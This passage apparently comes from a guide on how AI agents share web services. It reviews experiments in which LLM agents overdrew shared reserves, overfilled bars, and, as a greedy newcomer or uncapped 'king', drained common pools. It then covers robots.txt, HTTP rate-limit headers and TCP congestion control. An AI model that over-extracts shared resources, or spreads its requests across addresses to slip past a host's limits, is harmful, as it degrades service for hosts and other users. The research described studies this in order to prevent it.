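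Laws did not help when fish were scarce. When the lake's capacity shrank during the game, so that total supply only just matched what five agents needed, the success rate was 5% with or without laws. With an even smaller lake that could not feed everyone, the rate was zero without laws and 2.5% with them. Giving the agents on this smaller lake a common treasury of 100 units at the start raised the rate to 27.5%, mostly because they shared out the reserve and kept all five members.

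### The energy commons

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents stop limiting their use of a shared resource. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) manage electricity for users who have a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Together, the users need about 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night more than they produce, and the agents can draw this from a shared reserve that holds 60 kWh. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and does not refill naturally when it is empty.

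Each agent is prompted to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no request to conserve. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's withdrawals, and they do not know the sustainable level or that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The main comparison changed only how fast the reserve refills. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full on average, where 0 means it never ended a round below half full and 1 would mean it was always empty. Each range covers the three models, with ten runs each.

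| Fastest possible refill per round | Demand on the reserve per round | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 to 0.005 |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.39 to 0.58 |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as no one had to use less electricity. In the scarcest condition, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs and then had to rely on the public grid. At the start of those runs, demand exceeded the maximum refill by 1.83 kWh a round, so each agent could have closed its share of the gap by cutting its nightly use by about 5%.

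To check whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a *social planner* would do if it chose one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time, counting each round 95% as much as the one before. Under that policy, the reserve never fell below half full. They found that four purely self-interested agents would also preserve the reserve if they gave the future the same weight. These agents would drain it about as badly as the language models did only if each round counted 90% as much as the one before.

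So selfishness alone does not explain the result. The models used the reserve as impatient players would, though the experiment cannot show whether they were short-sighted, misunderstood the refill rule or failed to coordinate. The calculations assume an endless game and agents with fixed policies, so the match with the 90% figure is only approximate. Setting the models to reason longer cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference to the other two.

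### Crowded bars and roads

Unlike fish left in a lake, an empty place in a bar tonight can't be saved for later. Mori and Johnson studied this kind of scarcity in 43 runs of the El Farol game, with three or four agents, one or two places, and 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew how many players and places there were and saw recent attendance, but were not told that the other players were language models. An agent scored +1 if it went when there was room or stayed away when the others overfilled the bar, and −1 otherwise.

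When four agents each chose whether to go to a bar with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overfilled it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overfilled it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the bar would have been overfilled in 31.25% of rounds on average.

The coin is a demanding standard, because these payoffs reward an agent for going more than half the time. If all four agents randomised in their own interest, each would go about 65% of the time, the rate at which going and staying have the same expected payoff. They would then overfill the bar in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this and the larger ones did worse. This difference is uncertain, because the runs also varied in how the agents randomised and in the personalities their prompts gave them. The personalities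 had a large effect. In games with three agents and one place, groups told to be cautious overfilled it in 25% of rounds, and groups told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

Agents in Takata, Masumori and Ikegami's *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) kept attendance closer to capacity. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a grid for 1,000 steps, sending messages to their neighbours. The bar in the middle became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside were told so. In all ten runs, attendance climbed to the threshold and tended to settle slightly above it. Agents in the bar stayed put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room. But the prompt gave the agents no task or payoff, so crowding carried no penalty and leaving did not stop them from finishing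 a job.

Agents' behaviour also depends on how their history is presented to them. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. A road's cost to each agent was 210 plus 10 for every agent on it, so the best outcome was nine agents on each road, at a cost of 300 per agent. The researchers presented the history in eight ways, varying whether it was a full transcript or a short summary, whether it showed payoffs or *regret* (how much better the best choice would have been), and whether it covered everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

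When agents read full transcripts, the quieter road carried only about 15% of them in an average round, compared with about 40% when they read summaries. Each road still averaged about nine agents over the whole game, because the crowd swung from one to the other. A host that looked only at daily averages would miss swings like these.

The same formats had the opposite effect on costs when the researchers added a shortcut that creates Braess's paradox. If all 18 agents follow their own interest, they take the shortcut, and each has a cost of 360 instead of 300. An average of 17.7 agents took it when they read summaries of their own choices and regrets, compared with 4.7 when they read transcripts of payoffs and everyone's choices. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. Summaries made the agents better at finding the self-interested equilibrium, which lowered everyone's costs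 on the two-road network but raised them when the shortcut was available.

Copies of the same model have particular trouble choosing different actions. In *Theory of Scene* by Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), two copies had to collect eight balls within ten steps, and whenever both chose the same ball, neither got it. With no randomness in their output, they never finished, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped only partly, because the predictions were right about 30% of the time when the agents needed to choose different balls. The agents did better when each worked out a division of the whole job from what both could see, then took the part that matched its label. In GovSim, this method gave the group a total gain of 400, compared with 207 when agents predicted each other. An operator could apply the same idea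 by numbering its agents and telling them which service to use, or at which minute to use it, based on their numbers.

### Bidders that cooperate

Some agents do cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. In a game where each of two agents valued the whole resource at 2, each earned 0.5 if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 if both bid 0.1. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled on the higher, self-interested bids, while agents with a cooperative prompt and ten rounds to play moved to low ones. Yao and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that fairness was central to it.

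Much of this cooperation was due to the cooperative prompt, however. It told agents that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids together, and it recommended signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. Agents prompted only to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but gives less evidence about whether it would think of one. The cooperation was also at the seller's expense, since two bids of 0.1 bring in a fifth as much as two of 0.5. A host should not assume that agents that cooperate with each other will also consider the host's interests.

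In a second game, agents chose how much to produce. Within five rounds, two agents moved from 5 units each, the self-interested level, to 3.75, the best level for the pair. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, its partner retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the first agent cut back. Cooperation faded in the last two rounds. In larger groups, cooperation failed when agents could see only total output and not each other's choices, although they needed only the total to calculate their payoffs.

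### Why the results point different ways

The experiments differ most obviously in their instructions to the agents. The bidders were told to look for joint gains, the energy users were told to protect their own supply, and Takata's agents were given no instructions. Even very small changes in wording can matter. Rehm asked agents to vote under different conditions on the same law, which would expel a member. Adding a single sentence could raise the share who accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Therefore, a result about how cooperative a model is applies only to that model with that prompt.

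A known end date also weakens cooperation, as it did among the bidders. It cannot explain the overuse in the energy commons, because agents there did not know when the run would end. In the scarcest condition, they drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

Communication lets agents agree on a limit, as they mostly did in GovSim's discussions. The agents in Rehm's fishery could also talk, but nearly all of those groups failed once fish ran short. Talking seems to help a group find a sustainable level of use more than it helps members accept a loss.

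Similarity between agents causes trouble only in some of these games. In the fishery game, every agent should catch the same amount, ten tons, so identical reasoning does no harm if it is correct. The trouble comes in the bar and road games, where agents need to make different choices.

The last difference is whether agents can see the sustainable level of use. Telling older models this level helped them in GovSim, while the energy users had to infer it and exceeded it. Several of these differences usually make sharing harder for an agent visiting an ordinary website. It cannot talk to the other visitors, many of them may be copies of it, and it does not know how much traffic the site can handle.

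### What toy games can predict about a real API

A fishery is a poor model of most servers. Overfishing leaves fewer fish to breed, but a server that was too busy at noon can recover fully by one o'clock. GovSim better fits resources that past use depletes, such as a volunteer maintainer's patience. A monthly API allowance shared by a team is in between, because it can run out but renews on a fixed date however much the team used. The bar and road games are better models of requests that compete for the same second of server time.

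The agents in these games also know that they are sharing something, and the prompt usually asks them to decide how much to take. A deployed agent gets a task, such as comparing the prices of 200 hotels, and may never treat its request rate as a decision. The software around the model often sets that rate, and its defaults can prevent or cause overuse regardless of how much the model would choose to take. The games also rarely include the signals that real services send, such as an error message when a client needs to slow down.

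The experiments also used small groups of 2 to 20 agents, mostly copies of one model, and none used the strongest models available in late 2026. A figure such as 72.5% overload therefore should not go into a capacity plan. The findings most likely to carry over are qualitative: stating a limit helps, identical agents need something that makes them act differently, and agents that show restraint when a resource is plentiful may not when it is scarce. An operator can test each of these with its own agent on a copy of the service.

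### Are restrained agents out-extracted?

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking agents for restraint may be pointless if restraint disappears under scarcity, so a shared framework must enforce the limits. They reason that repeated interaction rewards the strategies that extract the most, and that an organisation whose agents respect a shared resource "is quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not". Their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites earlier work on shared resources, including GovSim, but does not test the claim itself.

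Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of a greedy newcomer in GovSim. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In at least one run, however, the newcomer cut its catch after the others talked to it.

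One agent can take more than the others without the fish stock collapsing. If the newcomer takes 22 tons a month and the other four cut back to 7 each, the total is still 50 and the fish recover, but the newcomer gets about three times as much as each of the others. If it takes more than 50 tons by itself, the stock shrinks even if the others take nothing.

Borah tested what happens when one agent has that much power. In one version of the $120 pool, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the other three took, but had the same $30 cap. In another, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds for six of the eleven models, with five runs per cell.

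| Model | Four equals | One capped boss | One uncapped king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

One agent without a cap usually destroyed the pool, whatever the other three did. It gained little by doing so, because taking the last $60 earns 20 points that round instead of 15, and nothing afterwards. Capping that agent at $30 protected the pool with GPT-5, but four of the other models still did worse than when all four agents were equal, so protecting the pool may require a lower cap.

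Mori and Johnson's results suggest that agents do badly when they ask for a congested service either very rarely or very often. The longest losing streak averaged 73.5 rounds for agents that asked for a place in about 20% of rounds, 35 for those that asked in about 85%, and under 11 for those that asked in about 59%. These agents played in different groups with different prompts and numbers of rounds, so the comparison does not prove that asking moderately often shortens losing streaks, but it also does not support the idea that the agents that ask most often always win.

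None of these experiments tests the most important step in the argument, that organisations will drop restraint because restrained agents lose out to others. Testing it would require operators who can see how their agents fare against others and change their instructions over time. The claim that organisations will do this quickly is therefore not based on any measurement.

The claim would not hold under several conditions. A host that limits each client removes most of the advantage of greed, as long as blocked clients cannot come back under new names. Reid and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, including quotas, prices and automatic throttling. Members of a small group who can see each other's choices can answer greed with persuasion or retaliation, as the fishermen and the producers did. An operator that sends much of the traffic also benefits from its own restraint. And some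 restraint has no downside for the user, such as running a price survey at night or keeping a copy of a page instead of fetching it again.

The claim is most convincing where none of this applies, such as in an open sale of a few hundred tickets to anonymous buyers. An agent that waits in such a sale loses its user's ticket to one that doesn't, and the host still gets the same rush of requests from everyone else.

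## Finding out what a host allows

Agents in the fishery experiments preserved the stock for longer when their prompt included the sustainable catch. Many hosts publish a similar figure for their services, and an agent should use it if there is one. The agent should check the host's documentation and terms of service first, then robots.txt, then the status codes and headers in each response. If these don't make clear what is allowed, the agent has to infer what the host would accept.

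The operator should read the documentation once for its whole fleet and build the limits into the software. If 10,000 copies of an agent each load a site's terms before starting work, the host has to serve 10,000 extra requests.

### Published limits

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the PubMed index of medical papers, publishes usage guidelines for programs that query its databases through its E-utilities API. It allows three requests a second from one network address, or ten with an API key. It asks people to run large jobs at weekends, or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. Eastern time on weekdays. It also asks developers to include an email address with their requests, so that it can try to contact them before blocking them.

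The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes company filings in its EDGAR database. It limits each user to ten requests a second, however many machines send them, and asks clients to put a company name and email address in the User-Agent header, the line in which a client identifies itself. OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, restricts how apps use its map images more than how fast they load them. It bans bulk downloads of large areas and asks apps to keep each image for as long as its caching headers allow, or for at least seven days.

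An operator needs to know what a host's limit applies to, such as an address or a user, as well as how high it is. A fleet of agents spread over 100 network addresses could send NCBI 300 requests a second without any address exceeding the limit of three, but that would defeat the limit's purpose of protecting the servers. The SEC's limit applies to all of a company's machines combined. It is less clear whether the SEC would count an AI service acting for 1,000 people as one user or 1,000, and the operator should assume one until the SEC tells it otherwise.

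Terms of service may also restrict automated access or keeping copies, however slowly an agent sends its requests. If the host offers an API, an agent should normally use it instead of loading web pages, because the host built it for programs and can set limits that suit them.

### Reading robots.txt

The robots.txt file below is for an imaginary site.

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
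Disallow: /*.pdf$
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /account/
```

Under RFC 9309, by Koster and colleagues, a client first finds the group of lines that applies to it. It looks for its own name, ignoring case, and uses the asterisk group only if no group names it. If several groups name it, it combines them. So ExampleBot has only one rule to follow in this file.

The client then compares the path it wants with each rule in its group, starting from the first character. It follows the longest matching rule, choosing an "allow" rule over an equivalent "disallow" rule. In a rule, an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a dollar sign marks the end of the path.

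| Client | Path | Longest matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OtherBot | /search?q=maps | Disallow: /search | Not allowed |
| OtherBot | /search/help | Allow: /search/help | Allowed |
| OtherBot | /guide.pdf | Disallow: /*.pdf$ | Not allowed |
| OtherBot | /guide.pdf?page=2 | None | Allowed |
| ExampleBot | /search?q=maps | None | Allowed |

The last row may not be what the host intended. When a host writes a group for one client, it has to copy into that group any general rules that should still apply to the client.

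A crawler may fetch anything from a site if its robots.txt file is missing, and Koster and colleagues count every status code from 400 to 499 as a missing file. If a server answers a request for robots.txt with 429 ("too many requests"), the crawler is therefore technically free to fetch the whole site, though a considerate crawler would slow down instead. Blocking a crawler's network address may also stop it from reading robots.txt, so Anthropic warns that blocking its addresses may not be a lasting way to opt out.

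Server errors (codes in the 500s) put the whole site off limits at first. If they continue for a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Otherwise it should not rely on a copy more than 24 hours old. OpenAI says its search system takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in a site's file.

The Crawl-delay line in the example sets a delay of ten seconds between requests. It is not part of RFC 9309, although the standard lets crawlers act on extra lines. Anthropic supports Crawl-delay. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that other crawlers may not, and proposes a new kind of file that could state such limits. An agent should follow the line anyway, because it states the pace the host wants. The operator also has to apply that limit to all its agents combined, since 10,000 agents that each wait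 ten seconds still send 1,000 requests a second.

### Does robots.txt cover a fetch that a user starts?

OpenAI lets hosts use robots.txt to control GPTBot, which collects training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which finds sites for ChatGPT's search results. It says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to a third agent, ChatGPT-User, because users start its fetches. OpenAI also says it does not use ChatGPT-User to crawl the web automatically. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation applied robots.txt to all three.

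Anthropic states that its bots honor robots.txt, and it does not exempt Claude-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. It says it wants its data collection to be transparent and not disruptive. It warns hosts that refusing Claude-User may make their sites less visible to people who use Claude. The policy does not cover the browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude to carry out tasks in, which are described on a separate page.

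*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether both companies' fetchers requested robots.txt and found that they behaved as their documentation describes. It also notes that xAI's documentation takes no position on robots.txt.

One argument for OpenAI's view is that a person can open the same page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt first. This argument works best when the user supplies the address, and is weaker when the user only asks a question and the software picks the pages, because one question can lead to many fetches. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use a page fetched for one user to answer questions from others. This reuse saves the host some requests but makes the fetcher less like a browser working for one person.

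Following Anthropic's view can deny users pages that the host would be happy to serve. A library may have written an asterisk rule years ago to keep its search results out of Google, without imagining that a borrower might send an assistant to look up one book. A rule that names the fetcher leaves much less doubt about what the host wants, so operators should give their fetchers distinct names. A sensible default is to obey a general rule whenever the software chose the page, because that is closest to crawling. Ignoring a general rule is easier to defend for a single fetch of an address that the user typed in.

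### Status codes and headers

Once an agent starts sending requests, the responses may carry further instructions.

| Signal | What it means | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has exceeded a rate limit | Stop, wait, then continue more slowly |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance | Wait before trying again |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses the request | Do not repeat it |
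| Retry-After | How long to wait, in seconds or until a given date | Send nothing before then |
| Cache-Control | Whether, and for how long, a client may reuse a copy | Use the copy instead of fetching again |
| RateLimit (draft) | How much of a quota is left, and for how long | Spread the remaining requests over that time |

Nottingham and Fielding (2012) introduced the code 429 in *Additional HTTP Status Codes* and asked servers to explain the limit in the response. In their example, the server returns a page stating a limit of 50 requests an hour for each logged-in user, with a Retry-After of 3,600 seconds. An agent should therefore read the text of a refusal as well as its code.

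Nottingham and Fielding let each server decide how to count requests. It might count them for one page, for the whole site or across several servers, and it might recognize the client by its login or by a cookie. So a client that gets a 429 on one page can't assume the next page has a separate allowance, and its operator should slow down every copy that shares an account or address. A busy server may also drop connections without responding, because even sending a 429 uses resources. If an agent's requests keep failing without explanation, it should slow down as it would after a 429.

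According to http.dev's *Retry-After*, a Retry-After header sent with a 503 gives the time when the host expects to be available again, and one sent with a 429 gives the time when the limit resets. HTTP does not oblige clients to wait, but the header is the most precise request a host can make in a refusal, and an agent has little excuse for ignoring it.

The Cache-Control header can make a request unnecessary by allowing a stored copy to be reused. A page marked "max-age=600" may be reused for ten minutes, so an operator that keeps one copy for its whole fleet can serve 10,000 users in that time with a single fetch. "Private" means that no cache serving several users should store the page, and "no-store" means that no cache should. Despite its name, "no-cache" allows a client to keep a copy but requires it to check with the server before each reuse. The client can ask the server to send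 the page only if it has changed since a certain date. If it has not, the server returns a short 304 response without the page.

### The draft RateLimit headers

A 429 arrives only after the client has gone too fast. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two headers that would let a host state its limits beforehand. The first describes the host's policy:

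```
RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=100;w=60,"daily";q=1000;w=86400
```

Here q is the quota and w is the period in seconds, so the client may send 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. At the full rate of 100 a minute, it would use up its daily quota in ten minutes. The second header gives the current position:

```
RateLimit: "default";r=50;t=30
```

A server might report that a client has 50 requests left for the next 30 seconds. Polli and colleagues ask clients to stay within that number but warn them not to treat it as a promise, because a busy server may refuse requests before the client reaches it. If the server's response also includes a Retry-After header, the client must follow that header instead.

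A client that sets its request rate by dividing the remaining quota (r) by the seconds until it resets (t) can send requests too fast. The draft gives the example of a policy of 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, an average of ten a second. If all 10,000 are still available ten seconds before the reset, the client would send 1,000 requests a second. It is safer to use the lower of that rate and the policy's average, and to set a maximum that no header can raise.

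The proposal also includes standard, machine-readable reasons for refusing a request. A server can report that the client has exceeded its quota, that the server is temporarily short of capacity, or that the pattern of requests looks malicious or accidental. An agent that receives the third reason should stop and alert its operator, because the most likely cause is a fault that waiting will not fix.

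The headers are not yet a standard. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, found the technical design of version 10 sound but marked it "Not Ready" because of many small problems. Version 11, dated 23 May 2026, was still a working-group document and was due to expire on 24 November 2026. Many hosts send rate headers of their own design, and the same header name can mean different things on different sites. Some hosts give the reset time as a number of seconds and others as a timestamp. A client that mistook a timestamp for a number of seconds would wait more than 50 years, so an agent needs the host's documentation to read these headers correctly.

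### When nothing is written

A site with no API, no terms on automation and no robots.txt file still has limited capacity and people who depend on it. An agent can estimate what the host would accept by asking a few questions about its own plan.

The most important question is what would happen if every similar agent used the site at the same rate. To estimate this, the operator multiplies the planned rate by the number of its agents likely to use the site at the same time, then allows for other companies' agents. If it can't estimate the number, it can at least consider what triggers the agents' tasks. A news story or a school deadline will bring many agents at once, while requests for an old recipe will be spread out over time.

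An agent can also ask how fast a person would do the task. Most hosts choose servers to suit human visitors, who read one page before opening the next, so an agent that loads a page every ten seconds adds about as much load as one more visitor. The total number of requests matters too, because people eventually stop browsing. An agent left running at that pace makes 8,640 requests a day, more than any ordinary visitor would.

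An agent can also roughly estimate a host's capacity from who runs the site and how much work each request makes the server do. A volunteer's forum probably has less to spare than a national retailer, and searching a database usually takes more work than sending a fixed page. Slower responses are a warning, but they may come only after the server is already under strain. An agent should therefore start slowly and not speed up just to find the limit.

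The purpose of the service matters even when the load is small. A restaurant puts its menu online so people can decide whether to eat there. An agent comparing menus for a user fits that purpose, but one that books tables to resell them does not, even if it makes only one request an hour.

Finally, the operator can ask itself whether it would tell the host, under its own name, what the agent does and how often. If the plan works only because the agent poses as an ordinary browser or keeps changing its network address, the operator probably expects the host to object. This test doesn't catch honest mistakes, since an operator may willingly disclose a request rate without realizing it is far too high. A plan should pass all of these tests, because each can miss a problem that another reveals.

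### A town library catalogue

Suppose a user asks an agent which of the 60 novels on a school's summer reading list are on the shelf at the town library. The catalogue has no API, its terms do not mention automated use, its robots.txt returns a 404, and its responses include no rate-limit headers. No written rule stops the agent from running all 60 searches in ten seconds.

The school has given the same list to every family, so the operator assumes 20 of its agents will do this on the same evening. It guesses the server can handle ten searches a second and that other catalogue users make two. The table uses the simple queue formula from the discussion of delay near capacity. Without the agents, a search would take about 0.13 seconds.

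| Pace of each agent | Searches per second from 20 agents | Total with other users | Mean time per search | Time to finish the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a second | 120 | 122 | Queue keeps growing | 10 seconds, if the server could keep up |
| 1 every 2 seconds | 10 | 12 | Queue keeps growing | 2 minutes, if the server could keep up |
| 1 every 5 seconds | 4 | 6 | 0.25 s | 5 minutes |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 2 | 4 | 0.17 s | 10 minutes |

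One search every ten seconds is a good choice. It is close to a person's pace, other users will hardly notice it, and the user can probably wait ten minutes for a summer reading list. It also leaves a margin if the guess about capacity was too high. If the user is about to leave for the library and wants to know about one book, the agent should look it up at once.

The operator can reduce the load further by having its agents share results. All 20 need the same 60 results, which contain nothing personal, so they could share one set for a few minutes unless the catalogue's Cache-Control headers forbid it. That would cut 1,200 searches to 60. The plan also passes the last two tests, because the catalogue is meant for finding books and the operator would have no reason to hide what its agents were doing.

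The operator doesn't need to ask the library about this job, since answering an email would burden a librarian more than the searches would burden the server. But it should ask before copying the whole catalogue. Copying 80,000 records at one every ten seconds would take more than nine days, no borrower needs a full copy, and the library may be able to supply the records as a single file. The operator should also ask before running a job every night indefinitely, before doing anything that could affect other borrowers, or when it can't tell whether the server can handle the load.

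The operator should send that request itself, because hundreds of agents each asking permission would use up a librarian's time, which is also a shared resource. One message is enough if it gives the operator's name, the purpose, the number and timing of requests, and a contact who can stop the job. If nobody replies, the operator does not have permission for the larger job, and its agents should use the catalogue only as an ordinary borrower would.

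## Setting a request rate and backing off

In the library example, the operator chose one search every ten seconds by guessing the server's capacity. The guess may be wrong, and spare capacity changes from minute to minute, so an agent also needs a rule for slowing down and speeding up. Internet traffic has followed such a rule since the late 1980s. The rule runs in the senders' own software, so they can change it.

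### The congestion collapse of 1986

Computers send data over the internet in packets, and a sender repeats any packet that the receiver does not acknowledge in time. In October 1986, these repeats nearly stopped traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that throughput fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. The internet had about 10,000 users at the time, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

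Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels found that the senders' timers were making the congestion worse. When the network was busy, acknowledgements came late, and senders repeated packets that were only delayed. The copies made the network busier, which delayed more acknowledgements. The standard timer rule could cope only with loads of up to about 30% of capacity. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) points out that this kind of collapse is stable, so it can continue after whatever set it off has passed.

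The remedy went into TCP, the protocol that browsers and many other programs use to send data. It works as follows:

1. A sender starts with one packet. Each acknowledgement lets it have one more packet on the way at a time, so this number doubles with every round trip.
2. When a packet goes missing, the sender assumes that the network is full. It notes half the current number and starts again from one.
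3. Once it is back at that half, it adds only one packet per round trip.
4. If the same packet fails repeatedly, the sender waits exponentially longer before each new attempt.

Jacobson tested this with four simultaneous transfers over one slow link. The new rules cut repeated packets from 4,000 out of 11,000 to 89 out of 8,281, and raised the speed of the slowest transfer from 0.5 to 4.5 kilobytes a second.

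TCP senders also slow down without any calculation, because they wait for an old packet to arrive before sending a new one. An agent can do the same by keeping only one request open at a time. If the server answers in 0.1 seconds, the agent can send ten requests a second. If answers start taking two seconds, it sends one request every two seconds. The agent still needs a maximum rate when the server is fast.

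### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

Steps 2 and 3 combine *additive increase*, which raises the rate by a fixed amount while there is spare capacity, with *multiplicative decrease*, which cuts the rate by a fixed proportion when there is none. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed that this combination leads clients towards equal shares from any starting point. Suppose two clients use a server that can handle 100 requests a second, and one starts five times as fast as the other.

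| Step | Client A | Client B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Both add 20 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| Both halve | 15 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Both add 25 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Both halve | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Both add 25 | 45 | 55 | 100 | 10 |
| Both halve | 22.5 | 27.5 | 50 | 5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap, so the rates converge over time. Other combinations don't make them converge. If both clients multiplied their rates on the way up and on the way down, B would stay five times as fast as A. If they added and subtracted fixed amounts, the gap would stay at 40.

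Both clients need only a signal that the server is full. They don't need to know the server's capacity, each other's rate or even that the other exists. But Chiu and Jain assume that every client gets this signal at the same time, and web servers often send a 429 only to the client that has exceeded its own limit. The result therefore applies better to general overload, when a server slows down or returns errors for everyone.

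An agent has to raise its request rate more cautiously than it lowers it because, as Jacobson explains, it is easy to saturate a network and hard for the network to recover. An agent that controls its pace by setting the wait between requests can raise its rate too fast. Shortening the wait by 0.1 seconds raises the rate from 1 request a second to about 1.1 if the wait was 1 second, but from 5 to 10 if it was 0.2 seconds. Jacobson notes that clients built this way seem to oscillate badly. The agent should instead add to its rate and calculate the wait from that.

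An agent should choose a top speed beforehand, based on the host's limits or a person's pace, and use additive increase only to return to that speed after slowing down. A TCP sender with enough data to send keeps speeding up until packets go missing, which does the network little harm, but an agent that did this on a volunteer's server would repeatedly overload it. An agent can also slow down before it is refused, by treating slower responses as an early sign of overload. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how a 1994 version of TCP began using longer delays in this way to detect congestion.

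### A client that never slows down

Suppose client B in the table never halves its rate. A and B reach 30 and 70 as before, but only A halves, to 15. They share the spare capacity equally, which takes them to 22.5 and 77.5, and A halves again. A's highest rate falls by a quarter in every round, to 16.9, then 12.7, until B has nearly all the capacity.

Floyd gives results from a simulation in which three TCP senders shared a link with one sender that ignored lost packets. The figures are percentages of the link's capacity.

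| Sent by the sender that never slows | Delivered for it | Delivered for the three TCP senders | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The aggressive sender gained nothing by going above 9%, because a slower link further along could carry no more. Its extra packets took up capacity on the shared link and were then dropped. Similarly, an agent wastes a server's time if it fetches 500 pages when its model will use only 50.

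Hosts can limit this damage by giving each client an equal turn. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998) simulated a router that did this for four senders. When one sender never slowed down, it got about 25% of the link and almost nothing went to waste, but when three never slowed down, the link delivered only 35% of its normal useful traffic. A host's limits therefore can't fully replace restraint by clients.

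Clients can also harm everyone else while being fair to each other. The first version of BBR, Google's method for controlling sending rates, did not slow down in response to lost packets. *Model-Based Insights on the Performance, Fairness, and Stability of BBR* (2022) finds that when several such senders share a link with little room for waiting packets, they divide it equally among themselves but keep sending more than it can carry. With many senders, the loss rate approaches 20%. The BBR senders continue at the same speed, while senders that respond to losses get very little of the link. A fleet of identical agents could crowd out other visitors in the same way and still look fair in its operator's figures.

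In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked what would happen if every TCP sender adjusted its behaviour to get as much data through as possible. The network would still have worked reasonably well with older versions of TCP, but would have become very inefficient with newer versions, which recover from lost packets more easily. A simple rule in the routers was enough to fix this, without keeping a record of each sender. Jacobson had already argued that senders can keep total traffic within capacity but can't ensure fair shares, because enough information is available only where their traffic meets.

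TCP implementations still slow down when the network is congested, probably in part because the code is in the operating system, where few people change it. An agent's request rate is easier to change, because an operator can do it in a settings file. Floyd worried that companies would compete to sell a "faster TCP" until none of their implementations slowed down for congestion, and companies that sell agents have the same temptation.

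### Token buckets

A *token bucket* limits a client's average rate but allows short bursts. Tokens enter the bucket at a steady rate until it is full, and each request uses one. If the bucket is empty, the client waits. If the bucket gains one token a second and holds up to ten, an agent that has been idle can load ten pages at once and then one a second. In any period of t seconds it can send at most 10 + t requests.

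The size of the bucket matters when a host has a strict limit, such as NCBI's three requests a second. A bucket that holds three tokens and gains three a second lets an agent send six requests within one second. A bucket that holds one token and gains two a second keeps the agent within the limit.

### Backoff and jitter

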